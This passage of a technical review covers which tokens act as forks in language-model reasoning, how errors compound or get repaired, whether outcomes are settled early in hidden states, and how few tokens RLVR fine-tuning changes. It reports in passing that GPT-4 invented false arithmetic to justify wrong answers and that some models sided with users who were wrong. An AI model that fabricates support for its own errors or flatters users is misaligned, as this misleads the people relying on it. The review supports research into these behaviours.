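Researchers disagree even about which words have high entropy. *Self-Reflective Generation at Test Time* (2025) flags uncertain tokens in two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and most of the flagged tokens are function words and connectives, as Wang and colleagues would expect. But *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) finds mainly mathematical terms and line breaks among the 1% of tokens with the highest entropy. In that study, "But" and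 "Wait" are instead common among the least probable tokens.

| Source | How it selects tokens | Typical tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Highest average entropy per word | "wait", "however", "suppose" |
| *Self-Reflective Generation at Test Time* | Entropy above a moving threshold | "the", "so", "but", "perhaps", "if" |
| *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* | Top 1% by entropy | "sqrt", "times", line breaks |
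| Lin and colleagues | Resampling after every token of wrong solutions | Numbers, function words, punctuation |

The disagreement may come partly from different ways of counting. Averaging uncertainty per word favours words that are uncertain nearly every time they appear, while counting flagged positions favours common tokens, even if most of their occurrences are predictable. The models and problems also differ.

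The model may be unsure about connectives partly because one can easily replace another. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) changes what the prompt reveals about the answer and recalculates the probabilities of the tokens in 400 solutions. Words such as "But", "So", "Let" and "Wait" often had the largest changes in probability. Largely the same words had the largest rises and the largest falls, so a large change did not identify tokens that favoured the correct answer.

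Resampling also finds forks in less obvious places. In GPT-3.5's text, for example, it found forks at a bracket and a digit. In the birthday-party problem from *The Direction of Ignorance*, "invited" had a probability of 16% but ranked behind both a comma and "and". With three tokens at 16% or more, the entropy must have been at least about 0.85 nats, so an entropy test would have found this position, but a list of reasoning words would have missed it.

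Training can also change which words are forks. Pang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in several ways to match figures in company reports, then applied their resampling test. With RLVR alone, common forks included "but", "if" and "because". When they used SFT on worked examples before RLVR, the forks were more often task words, such as "different", "annual" and "operating income". Some of these, like "different", may simply state the verdict.

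### Fork-Think's mathematical symbols

In *Fork-Think with Confidence*, Al-Khalili, Hakim and colleagues (2026) let a model write up to 2,048 tokens by greedy decoding, find the position where it is least confident, sample 32 continuations from there and take the most common answer. Across three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, the tokens selected as forks on AIME problems were typically mathematical symbols, such as variables, digits, brackets, "=" and "+". They argue that a sign or a variable can decide whether the rest of a solution is correct.

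That is plausible, but the selection rule is doubtful. It scores each position by the average log-probability of its ten most likely tokens and picks the lowest score:

$$c_i = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\ln P(x_{ij})$$

If all ten tokens are equally likely, the score is −2.3, the highest possible value. If one token has 99.9% and the other nine share the rest equally, the score is −8.2. So the printed formula gives the lowest score when the model is most certain. If the software uses this formula, the symbols are low-entropy tokens, which would fit Wang and colleagues' finding that parts of formulas are usually predictable.

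A comparison of selection rules supports this reading. With an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on the 2024 AIME, accuracy was 86% whether branch points were chosen by highest score, by highest entropy or by the original rule, and it was also 86% when all 32 solutions were sampled from the start. The highest-score and highest-entropy rules also used the same number of tokens. On these 30 problems, branching where the model was certain gave the same accuracy as branching where it was uncertain. The method saved tokens because the branches shared the first part of the text, but this is not evidence that the selected symbols were forks.

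### The case of "wait"

"Wait" is the best-known supposed fork, because reasoning models often write it before they reconsider a step. In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) measured the average probability of words at the start of a new paragraph in correct and incorrect solutions by two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models.

| Model and word | Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions |
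|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, "Wait" | 15.4% | 25.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, "Therefore" | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| QwQ-32B, "Alternatively" | 7.8% | 17.8% |
| QwQ-32B, "Therefore" | 7.6% | 3.6% |

This does not mean that "wait" leads to wrong answers, because hard problems give a model more reason to reconsider and also make it more likely to fail. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the models use the word to revise mistakes, but they do not claim to have established a cause.

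They also interrupted the DeepSeek model at different points and made it answer immediately. In solutions that reached the correct answer, the probability of that answer typically rose in one sudden jump. Many occurrences of "wait" came before the jump, while the model was still exploring alternatives. Others came after it, when the model was usually just checking the answer it had reached. The word can therefore start a new line of reasoning before the jump but change nothing after it.

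But the decisive moment may come before the jump. In the problem about binary digits, Bogdan and colleagues found that a model could commit to the right method well before it would give the right answer if interrupted. A "wait" long before the jump could have made it possible, and only resampling from that point would show whether it did.

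## After a wrong turn, does the model stay on that path or recover?

A wrong step in a solution can make further wrong steps more likely, because the model has learned to write text that fits what came before. But the model can also correct the step later, and models differ widely in how often they do this.

### A token as evidence about the text

Training texts are of many kinds. A line of algebra may come from a textbook, or from a forum post by a student who is about to get the answer wrong. The prefix rarely settles which kind of text it belongs to, so the best prediction is an average over the possibilities:

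$$P(x_t\mid x_{<t}) = \sum_\theta P(\theta\mid x_{<t})\,P(x_t\mid x_{<t},\theta)$$

$\theta$ is a kind of text, or latent context ("latent" because the text does not state it). The first factor is the probability of each kind given the prefix, and the second is the probability of the next token in that kind of text. Each new token changes the first factor according to Bayes' rule, which multiplies the probability of each kind by the token's probability in that kind of text, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

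Suppose a prefix has a 90% chance of belonging to a careful solution, in which 1% of lines are wrong, and a 10% chance of belonging to a careless one, in which 20% are wrong (all these numbers are invented). The probability that the next line is wrong is therefore 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. If that line is wrong, the probability that the solution is careless rises from 10% to (0.1 × 0.2) / 0.029, or 69%. The risk of an error in the following line is then 14%, almost five times the original 2.9%. A second wrong line raises the probability of a careless solution to 98% and the risk to nearly 20%.

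A correct line is evidence of a careful solution, but only weak evidence, because lines are correct 99% of the time in careful solutions and 80% of the time in careless ones. It takes about 14 correct lines to undo the effect of one wrong line.

A reader who found the solution somewhere would be right to reason like this. But the wrong line may have come from an unlucky random draw by the model's own software, which is not evidence of how well the model can do algebra. The draw still affects what follows, because the model's prediction depends on the prefix, and the prefix now looks like the work of a careless student.

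This describes an ideal predictor, which a neural network may only approximate. Whether a model stays on the wrong path or recovers depends on what usually follows a mistake in its training texts. If corrections often follow mistakes in those texts, a wrong line also makes a correction more likely.

### Critical windows

The same picture can explain why a result is sometimes settled within a short stretch of text. In *Blink of an eye*, Li, Karan and Chen (2025) treat everything a model might write as a mixture of groups, such as stories about cats and stories about dogs. They delete the end of a finished cat story and have the model write a new ending. The new version will probably also be about a cat if the first mention of the cat remains, but may be about a dog if that mention was deleted. The critical window is the stretch where the text goes from fitting the larger group (animal stories)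 to fitting only the smaller one (cat stories).

Their main theorem states when a shortened text still leaves the choice open. Call the smaller group $A$ and the larger group $B$, and cut all texts at the same point. The theorem has two conditions:

- The beginnings of texts in $A$ and in $B$ are nearly indistinguishable, with a total variation distance of at most $\epsilon$.
- The beginnings of texts in $B$ and of all texts outside it are almost completely different, with a distance of at least $1-\epsilon^2$.

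If the model then completes beginnings taken from $A$, the distance between the resulting texts and ordinary texts from $B$ is at most

$$\epsilon\left(1+\frac{\max(1,W)}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $W$ is the total probability of the texts outside $B$ divided by that of the texts in $B$. With $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $W$ no greater than 1, the limit is about 0.085. In the example, the model would be committed to an animal story, but the fact that the original was about a cat would have almost no influence on the new version.

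The width of the window depends on how quickly the text reveals its group, so the theorem does not guarantee that the window is narrow. Li and colleagues work out a simplified case in which a strong solver steps towards the answer with a probability somewhat above 50%, and a weak solver with a probability equally far below 50%. In this case, the width depends on the gap between the two probabilities, not on the length of the solution. If the probabilities are 60% and 40%, even odds between the two solvers become 99 to 1 after about 57 steps on average, whether the whole solution has 200 steps or 20,000. A single distinctive word can shift the odds as much at once.

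To check the theory, researchers had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fill five blanks, each with a choice of two words, such as "Pirate" or "Ninja". They cut the answers off at different points and sampled 10,000 new completions. The probability of getting the same answers again jumped exactly where each chosen word's first letters appeared. One text can therefore contain several windows, each narrowing the possibilities further. The task's design nearly guarantees this result, because the answers differ only in those few tokens.

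Li and colleagues tested ordinary reasoning with 400 questions from each of seven benchmarks. They cut each solution at fixed fractions of its text and sampled 100 new endings from each cut. They counted a critical window wherever the probability of reaching the original answer rose by more than 50 percentage points between neighbouring cuts. On the MATH benchmark, windows appeared in 42.2% of solutions by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 30.2% by Phi-3 and 16.6% by Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. A window could span many tokens and need not contain a single forking token.

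Solutions with a window were 36 to 46 points less accurate on MATH. When a question is easy for the model, nearly every attempt gives the same answer from the start, which leaves no room for a jump. Windows therefore appear mostly on questions where the model could reach different answers, so the lower accuracy does not mean that windows cause mistakes.

One of their examples does show a model staying with its mistake. Phi-3 had to find the first term of a sequence in which neighbouring terms differ by a fixed amount $d$. It wrote the third term as the second term plus $2d$ instead of plus $d$. The rest of its algebra followed correctly from this mistake and gave 16/5 instead of 2.

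### False claims that support earlier ones

The later lines in that solution were sound. A model may also produce new false statements that support an earlier one. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) found this with GPT-4 and the version of GPT-3.5 then used in ChatGPT. They asked 500 yes-or-no questions of each of three kinds: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities.

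These questions are hard to answer without intermediate steps, but both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. GPT-4 was right on only 16.6% of the questions and GPT-3.5 on 39.9%. After a wrong answer, the models tried to justify it. For instance, GPT-4 denied that 9,677 is prime and claimed that it equals 13 × 745, which is 9,685. When Zhang and colleagues asked about such claims in a new conversation, without the wrong answer before them, GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims and GPT-3.5 rejected 67%.

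The accuracy figures exaggerate how often this happens in ordinary use. Every number in the first set was prime, so a model with a habit of answering "No" would get nearly all of them wrong. The follow-up questions have a similar weakness, because the correct answer to a question about a false claim is always "no". Still, the false claims were often simple, and the models made them immediately after a first token that needed support.

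Asking the models to think step by step delayed their commitment to an answer. It eliminated errors on the senator questions and reduced the error rate to at most 10% for prime numbers and 30% for flights. Raising the temperature made little difference, as expected if the errors came from the first token's effect on the rest of the text and not from random sampling later on.

In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) checked individual claims in long factual answers by open-weight models. In the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported if it followed an unsupported claim rather than a supported one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the factor was 1.71. The larger model still made fewer unsupported claims overall. After a supported claim, its next claim was unsupported 29% of the time, compared with 74% for the smallest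 model. Multiplying 29% by 1.71 gives a rate of about 50% after an unsupported claim, which is still well below the smallest model's rate.

Neighbouring claims often concern the same obscure detail, so two false ones could both reflect missing knowledge. Chakrabarti partly addressed this with an intervention that used a stronger model as a reference. Where the two models disagreed strongly, it made tokens with unusual disagreement less likely. Doing this only in the text between two claims prevented 21% to 60% of the second false claims. But each of these steps used information from the reference model, so some of the benefit may come from that model's better knowledge.

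Token entropy would be a poor way to detect this kind of error. It rose at the first unsupported claim, but half of that increase disappeared within one token, while the disagreement with the stronger model took three to five tokens to fall by half. Words that fit a false name well soon follow it, and these are easy to predict.

### Mistakes in the model's own history

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) planted mistakes to test whether past mistakes cause new ones. Their task requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns each of a set of five-letter words a whole number from −99 to 99. At each turn the user gives one word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to the running total and states the new total.

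Nearly all the models Sinha and colleagues tested got the first turn right, but even the best of the first group, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation grew. Length alone could have caused this, so they kept the length fixed and varied only the error rate in the history. They replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

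Both causes mattered. Even with an error-free history, smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, while very large models, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, stayed close to perfect. But accuracy fell in the large models too as the history contained a larger share of planted errors that looked like the model's own. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning.

The scoring rule counts a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. A model that ignored the wrong total and gave the true sum would therefore be marked wrong for correcting the error. This can hardly explain the results, because the same models could not add more than about six numbers in one turn without writing out the steps.

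The latent-context account predicts the effect, since a long list of wrong totals is strong evidence that the next one will be wrong too. It may also explain why larger models are no less prone to the effect. They are better at continuing a pattern from examples in the prompt, and in this case the examples are wrong totals.

Qwen3's thinking models, which write a chain of reasoning before each answer, did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to produce a correct result instead of the most likely continuation. Another explanation they offer is that removing old reasoning from the conversation may help the models handle each turn afresh. In the reasoning texts the researchers inspected, the models did not refer to their earlier answers.

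Removing earlier turns from the context also helped models without a thinking mode. This supports the second explanation, because a shorter context contains fewer mistakes to imitate. Telling the models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem, perhaps because the mistakes remained in the context. If a task depends on the full conversation, however, deleting earlier turns would remove needed information along with the mistakes.

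Thinking also made long calculations possible within a single turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers while staying at or above 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. If mistakes were independent, GPT-5 must have left at most about one mistake uncorrected per 9,750 additions. We can't tell from the test how many mistakes it made and then corrected.

### How often a model repairs a mistake

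Even a modest rate of repair changes what happens in long texts. Suppose a text leaves the right path with probability $e$ at each step and returns with probability $r$ at each step once it has left. In the long run, the share of time on the right path is

$$\frac{r}{e+r}$$

If $e$ is 1% and $r$ is 5%, the share is 83%. If $r$ is 0.1%, the share is 9%. If $r$ is zero, the result is the steady decay in LeCun's formula.

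*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (Theron, 2026) reports how often four models that were not trained as reasoning models recovered from an error. The models worked through school and competition mathematics problems in numbered steps, and after each step stated their confidence in it and in the solution so far. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, located the first wrong step using a reference solution. The analysis includes only problems that a model solved in 15% to 85% of its attempts, so the model was able to reach the correct answer. The last column of the table shows the share of solutions that contained an error but still ended in the correct answer.

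| Model | Solutions with an error | Correct answer anyway | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 701 | 120 | 17% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 761 | 72 | 9% |
| Phi-4 | 66 | 5 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 489 | 34 | 7% |

Even these low figures may be too high. Claude Opus 5.5 reported an error in 3 out of 100 solutions known to be free of errors. At that rate, about 20 of Qwen's 34 apparent recoveries would be solutions that never went wrong.

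The models' stated confidence barely changed when they made errors. At the first wrong step, average confidence was between 95% and 99.9%. Confidence fell by at least 10 points at under 9% of these steps for Llama and under 2% for the other models. Stated confidence was little better than chance at distinguishing a wrong step from a correct one at the same position.

Theron then replaced the confidence ratings after the wrong step and sampled new continuations. A rating of 10% led to the correct answer more often than a rating of 95%, by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points depending on the model and instructions. The highest recovery rate, 38.5%, came when the prompt also told the model to rethink. So the models could repair many more errors than they normally did, but they rarely wrote anything that would start a repair. Their usual ratings of nearly 100% may even have made recovery less likely,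 since a correction seldom follows a step marked as certain.

Adding doubt after a correct step, with the same low rating, reduced the share of correct answers by up to 22.8 points. If the gain after wrong steps and the loss after correct steps are equally large, adding doubt helps only when more than half of the steps that receive it are wrong. A program that inserts "wait" at random would then do more harm than good in a mostly correct solution.

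Reasoning models learn to raise such doubts themselves. In 2023 Zhang and colleagues suggested training models on texts that contain a wrong solution, an admission of the mistake and then the right solution. Reinforcement learning has since produced similar behaviour, because it rewards a correct final answer even if the model took a wrong turn. The change of method in the binary digits problem is an example. Theron's rates should therefore not be applied to reasoning models, which may recover far more often.

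Qwen3's thinking models could ignore a mistake planted in an earlier answer because they began each new turn with fresh reasoning. A mistake in the current chain of reasoning stays in the prefix until the model writes its answer, so this result does not show how well the models recover from that kind of mistake.

### Was the result settled before the fork?

The result may already be fixed before the model writes the token that seems to cause a wrong turn. Bigelow and colleagues found sharp forks in GPT-3.5's texts, which fits the idea that the result is settled as the model writes. Other researchers have looked for earlier signs of the result in the hidden states, the numbers inside the network as it processes each token.

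Finding such signs does not by itself prove an early decision. Given a model and a way of picking tokens, the prefix determines both the hidden states and the outcome distribution. Information about that distribution is therefore always present in some form, even when the odds are 50–50. The important questions are whether the distribution already overwhelmingly favours one result and whether a simple method can read the distribution from the hidden states.

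Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, sampled ten responses to each prompt from four open-weight reasoning models. The prompts tested behaviours such as refusing a request or siding with a user who was in the wrong. Depending on the model and the behaviour, between 23% and 88% of prompts produced both possible results. On the rest, all ten responses agreed, which suggests that the result was settled before the reasoning began. But with only ten responses, a behaviour that had a 5% chance of appearing in each would be missed about 60% of the time.

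Kortukov and colleagues resampled after each sentence and found that slightly different wording could be followed by very different results. In one example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B complied with a request 70% of the time when the first sentence began "Okay, so I need to" and 40% of the time when it began "Alright, so I need to". Each figure comes from ten continuations, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

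Researchers read the hidden states with a probe, a simple statistical model trained to predict a quantity from them. Kortukov and colleagues trained probes on the hidden states at the end of each sentence. These probes predicted with 64% to 91% accuracy which behaviour was more likely to follow. Probes trained only on final answers, where the behaviour has already happened, were much worse at predicting it in advance, so the signs of a coming refusal apparently differ from those of a refusal already in the text.

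A probe might succeed merely because the text so far reveals the outcome. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested this with two probes that predicted the answers of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. One used Llama's own hidden states, and the other used those of Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a different model that read the same text. The average KL divergence between the predictions and the true outcome distribution was 0.11 nats with Llama's hidden states and 0.19 with Gemma's, compared with 0.85 for always predicting the most common answer. Most of the information could therefore be recovered from the text using a different model, but Llama's hidden states seemed to contain something more.

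That extra information may be smaller than it looks. Llama is the larger of the two models, and a more capable second model might have closed part of the gap. The test also covered only ten multiple-choice problems, and the probes were tested on new positions in texts they had been partly trained on. The outcome distribution changes little between forks, so neighbouring positions often have almost the same answer.

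Zur and colleagues also tried to steer the model toward a given answer by changing its hidden states as it wrote. They added the average difference between hidden states in texts that reached that answer and texts that did not. In a problem about profit and loss, this often produced the correct answer, a profit of 3%, until the model wrote the word "loss". After that, it almost never worked. Across positions, the success of steering had a correlation of 0.57 with the probability that the model would have given the answer without it. The steering experiments covered only four examples, but they fit the idea that the answer was undecided until the model wrote "loss".

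Intervening before the model starts reasoning can also change its decision. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports that hidden states at the end of the prompt predict whether a model will call an external tool, such as a program that plays music. Altering these states in Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B changed both the reasoning and the decision in some cases. In one, the model had correctly declined to play music because it had no tool for this. After the intervention, it tried to play music with the volume control. This shows that the early signal can influence the decision, and that the decision was not yet fixed.

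When a model writes rhyming verse, the word it plans to end a line with can shape the words before it. Kortukov and colleagues cite studies of this by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic in 2025 and by Hanna and Ameisen in 2026. Hanna and Ameisen count a model as doing latent planning only if an internal representation influences both a future token and the text that has to lead up to it. They find this in mid-sized models that complete rhyming couplets, and the ability grows with model size. If the first line ends in "night", for example, a model might represent "light" in advance and mention a lamp earlier in the second line. Replacing an ordinary word in that line might then have little effect on its ending, because the plan would steer the text back to "light". A fork would be more likely at a point where the model could have formed a different plan.

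A model can both plan ahead and decide as it writes, even within one text. Which description fits depends on how much of the result the prefix already determines and how much of it the network has already worked out.

| Situation | New samples from the prompt | Hidden states before the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The model almost always refuses a certain request | Nearly all end in refusal | Can reveal the refusal |
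| The model reliably solves a long calculation | Nearly all give the same number | May not yet contain the number |
| Two likely tokens lead to different answers | The answers differ | Can reveal the probabilities, but not the result of the draw |

In the long calculation, anyone who samples enough solutions can predict the result, but the model may still need to write out the steps to produce it. Deleting those steps could make the answer wrong, even though the outcome distribution never changed as the model wrote them. In the last row, random sampling determines the answer, so no probe could predict it in advance. Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so the prompt already determines the answer.

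## How many tokens does fine-tuning change, and do those few explain its effect?

To see what fine-tuning has changed, researchers usually let the fine-tuned model write a text and check what the base model would have predicted at each position. Both models then predict each token from the same preceding text, so an early difference can't make every later token look changed.

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had Meta's chat model Llama-2-7b-chat answer 1,000 requests by greedy decoding, then checked how its base model ranked each token. The chat model's token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. In a comparison that included two other pairs of models of the same size, 5% to 7% of tokens ranked fourth or lower.

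The tokens that ranked so low mostly concerned style or safety, such as "However", "Here", "sorry" and "cannot". Where an answer stated a fact, both models usually ranked the same token first. In one example, the answer to the user's question was "Chihuahua", which the base model also ranked first. Lin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to write in the style of an assistant, and that most of the knowledge comes from pretraining.

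The comparison favours the base model, because the base model reads a prefix that the chat model wrote. It can continue "Thank you for asking! The" with a fluent answer, but given only the question, it may repeat the question or invent new ones. The 77.7% therefore measures agreement on text the chat model wrote, and the base model's own text could be very different.

Ranks also don't show how much probabilities change. If fine-tuning raises a token from 51% to 99%, the token stays in first place, but the model now samples it almost every time. If two tokens at 50.1% and 49.9% swap probabilities, the first choice changes, but the model behaves almost exactly as before.

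### Comparing whole distributions

*Sparse but Critical* avoids this problem by comparing the full list of probabilities. Its measure is the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12 D(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

Here $D$ is the KL divergence. Unlike KL divergence, JS divergence stays the same when $P$ and $Q$ are swapped, and it can't exceed 0.693 nats. If the base model assigns two tokens 50% each and the trained model assigns them 90% and 10%, the JS divergence is about 0.10 nats. The Qwen team treats positions above 0.1 as high-divergence.

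The two RLVR versions of Qwen2.5-32B came from different training recipes. DAPO restricts changes to the model less than SimpleRL does. It has no constraint that keeps the model close to its starting point, and it lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster. On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved about 8% of problems, the SimpleRL version 25.5% and the DAPO version 44.8%. The DAPO version, which improved more, also changed more, with over 83% of positions left nearly unchanged compared with over 98% for SimpleRL.

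These shares depend partly on how the team truncated the probabilities. Before comparing the models, it kept only the most probable tokens that together reached at least 70%, as it did when sampling. If one token has 71% in the base model and 99% in the trained model, only that token is kept in both, and the divergence is zero. If there were only two possible tokens, the divergence between the full distributions would be about 0.09 nats. The truncated figure is right for texts sampled with this setting, since both models would always pick the same token. The team also calculated the divergence without truncation and again found almost no change at the vast majority of positions.

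### Where the changes fall

On average, the divergence was highest at the beginning of a solution, fell in the middle and rose slightly towards the end. The Qwen team links the early changes to choosing an approach and the late ones to formatting the answer and stopping. Lin and colleagues also found that the chat model differed most from its base model in the first few tokens. But individual solutions varied widely, and large changes could occur anywhere.

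The changed tokens included many function words, words used in reasoning and parts of equations. The word alone was a poor predictor of whether the two models would diverge. For example, "the" was one of the most common tokens at high-divergence positions, but the models agreed closely at most of its occurrences.

Most of the unchanged positions had low entropy. DAPO changed positions across a wide range of entropy, sometimes overriding a confident prediction, while SimpleRL mainly changed positions where the base model was already uncertain.

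In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with a version they had trained using GRPO, a common RLVR method, and found a closer link to uncertainty. They marked the 10% of positions with the largest KL divergence between the two models. A randomly chosen marked position had higher entropy than a randomly chosen unmarked one about 95% of the time. This is consistent with the wide range under DAPO, because entropy is close to zero at so many positions that even a moderate value is higher than most.

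At high-divergence positions, RLVR mostly promoted tokens that were already likely under the base model. At about 30% of these positions, the trained and base models had the same first choice but gave it different probabilities. The trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three at more than 80% of these positions with DAPO and more than 90% with SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's first choices, and almost none of SimpleRL's, had a probability below 1% in the base model.

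The team also followed a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, through its training. The divergence grew steadily, but much faster at the positions that changed most.

### Supervised fine-tuning changes more

For comparison, *Sparse but Critical* includes a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained by SFT on 42,000 worked solutions. The changes were larger and more numerous. The divergence was higher throughout the text but still peaked at the start. SFT also promoted more tokens from outside the base model's top three, and more tokens to which the base model had given very low probabilities.

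SFT also changed the weights more than reinforcement learning did. The team added up the absolute changes in all the weights and divided the total by the combined size of the old and new weights. With the same number of examples and training steps, the change for Qwen2.5-32B was 0.14% after reinforcement learning and 0.35% after SFT. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it was 0.14% after reinforcement learning and 0.94% after SFT.

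The source of the training texts may explain part of this difference. The SFT solutions came from a dataset distilled from another model, DeepSeek-R1, so Qwen had to learn that model's way of writing along with its methods. In RLVR, a model learns from its own attempts, to which it already assigns high probability. A fairer test of the training method would use SFT on correct solutions that Qwen wrote itself.

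SFT does not always produce such broad changes. Two of the three fine-tuned models that Lin and colleagues compared had learned to chat through SFT alone, and they too chose a token outside the base model's top three at no more than 7% of positions. Learning to answer politely may require fewer changes than learning to write thousands of tokens of reasoning in another model's style.

Test scores suggest that SFT can also damage other abilities more than GRPO does. In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on programming-contest problems. Its average mathematics score fell from 64.2 to 43.4 with SFT but rose slightly to 65.1 with GRPO. When they rewrote the problems as everyday stories and based the worked solutions on a program's actual steps, the score after SFT was 65.0, so the data mattered as much as the method. These scores don't measure how many tokens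 changed. The paper also lists the contest-problem results elsewhere under the names of two other methods, so it is unclear what training produced them.

### Cross-sampling

Counting changed positions doesn't show whether they cause the improvement. The Qwen team tested this with cross-sampling, in which two models write one text together. In the forward version, the base model writes most of it:

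1. Both models read the same prefix, and the software calculates the JS divergence between their predictions.
2. If the divergence is below a threshold, the base model picks the next token. If it is above, the trained model does.
3. The software adds the token to the text, and both models continue from there.
4. Once the trained model has intervened a set number of times, the base model finishes the solution alone, and the team checks the answer.

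In the reverse version, the trained model writes most of the text and the base model takes over where the two disagree. The threshold for Qwen2.5-32B was between 0.03 and 0.1 nats, depending on the experiment. The table shows how many tokens had to be replaced before the main writer's accuracy roughly matched the other model's.

| Test and trained version | Main writer | Replaced tokens per solution | Share of the text | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
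|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | Base | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | over 25% |
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | Trained | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | Base | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | Trained | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | Base | 13 | 1.5% | 5.3% | over 14% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | Trained | 31 | 4.7% | 12.7% | under 4% |
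| AIME 2025, DAPO | Base | 230 | 6.5% | 5% | over 33% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | Trained | 181 | 9.9% | 32% | under 4.5% |

The counts leave out interventions that produced the same token anyway. In the first row, the trained model took over at about 75 positions, and 38 of these interventions changed the text.

The replacements from the base model were mostly sensible words that a human reader would often consider interchangeable with the originals, but they still led to wrong solutions. On the 2025 AIME, accuracy fell slightly below that of the base model writing alone. With so few problems, this could be chance, but switching between two models may also do some harm itself.

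Accuracy rose or fell gradually as more tokens were replaced, and the first few replacements already had a measurable effect. The Qwen team takes this as evidence that the improvement comes from many decisions throughout a solution. No fixed number of replacements was enough for every solution, but each solution could still have had one decisive token. If that token came early in some solutions and late in others, average accuracy would also rise gradually.

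### What the replacements can prove

Part of the forward result follows from the measurements. In cross-sampling, the trained model picks the token wherever the two models' probabilities differ substantially, so only the positions where they are nearly the same add to the KL divergence between the mixed text and the trained model's. Suppose 1,000 such positions remain, with an average of 0.00001 nats each. The total is 0.01 nats, and by Pinsker's inequality the accuracy of the mixed text can't differ from the trained model's by more than about 7 percentage points. An appendix to *Sparse but Critical* derives a general bound of this kind. We should therefore expect the mixed text to recover the trained model's accuracy once that model picks the token at every position with a substantial difference. The experiment's main contribution is showing how few replacements this takes.

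A small share of the tokens can still be a large number. With DAPO, the 280 replaced tokens would fill a long paragraph. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so ten yes-or-no choices are enough to specify one, and the 280 tokens could carry far more information than that. The trained model also processes all the text so far at every step to determine where to intervene and which token to pick. Some of the mathematics may therefore come from the trained model, even though the base model writes over 90% of the text.

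Zhang, Lu and colleagues examined the replacements in 38 successful solutions from a similar experiment. About 75% were ordinary changes of wording, and only 2.2% were numbers. But each solution contained about 240 replacements, so about five were numbers, and correcting a single number can decide whether a calculation succeeds.

The Qwen team sampled 32 solutions to each of the 30 problems in a year's AIME, which reduces the effect of chance in sampling but doesn't make so few problems more representative. A similar experiment with another model, Mistral-Small-24B, gave results in the same direction.

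### Other tokens at other positions

If the positions matter, the same number of replacements at other positions should improve accuracy less. The Qwen team tested this with the DAPO version on the 2024 AIME by inserting the trained model's tokens at random positions. Accuracy improved only slowly as the number of replacements grew.

Replacing tokens at random positions is a weak control because the two models agree at most positions. Most of these replacements insert the token the base model would have written anyway, yet they still count as replacements. The comparison confirms that the trained model's influence comes from the positions where the models differ, but not that its choices there are better than any others.

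Zhang and colleagues ran a stricter test, which needs no threshold, on 120 problems from four years of the AIME. They used the trained model's most likely token wherever it differed from the base model's, and let the base model sample every other token. The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens, and those tokens recovered 90.5% of the improvement (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%). On the easier MATH-500 problems, the same method recovered between 87% and 107% of the improvement for three pairs of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

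Every solution written this way began with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening. The team therefore tested the effect of the opening alone, and the effect of using the base model's top-ranked token at the later positions where the two models disagreed.

| How Qwen3-4B-Base wrote its solutions | Correct answers | Share of the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Without help | 10.0% | 0% |
| Starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
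| Starting with "Alright", with its own first choice where the models disagreed | 14.7% | 51% |
| With the trained model's first choice where the models disagreed | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| The trained model alone | 19.3% | 100% |

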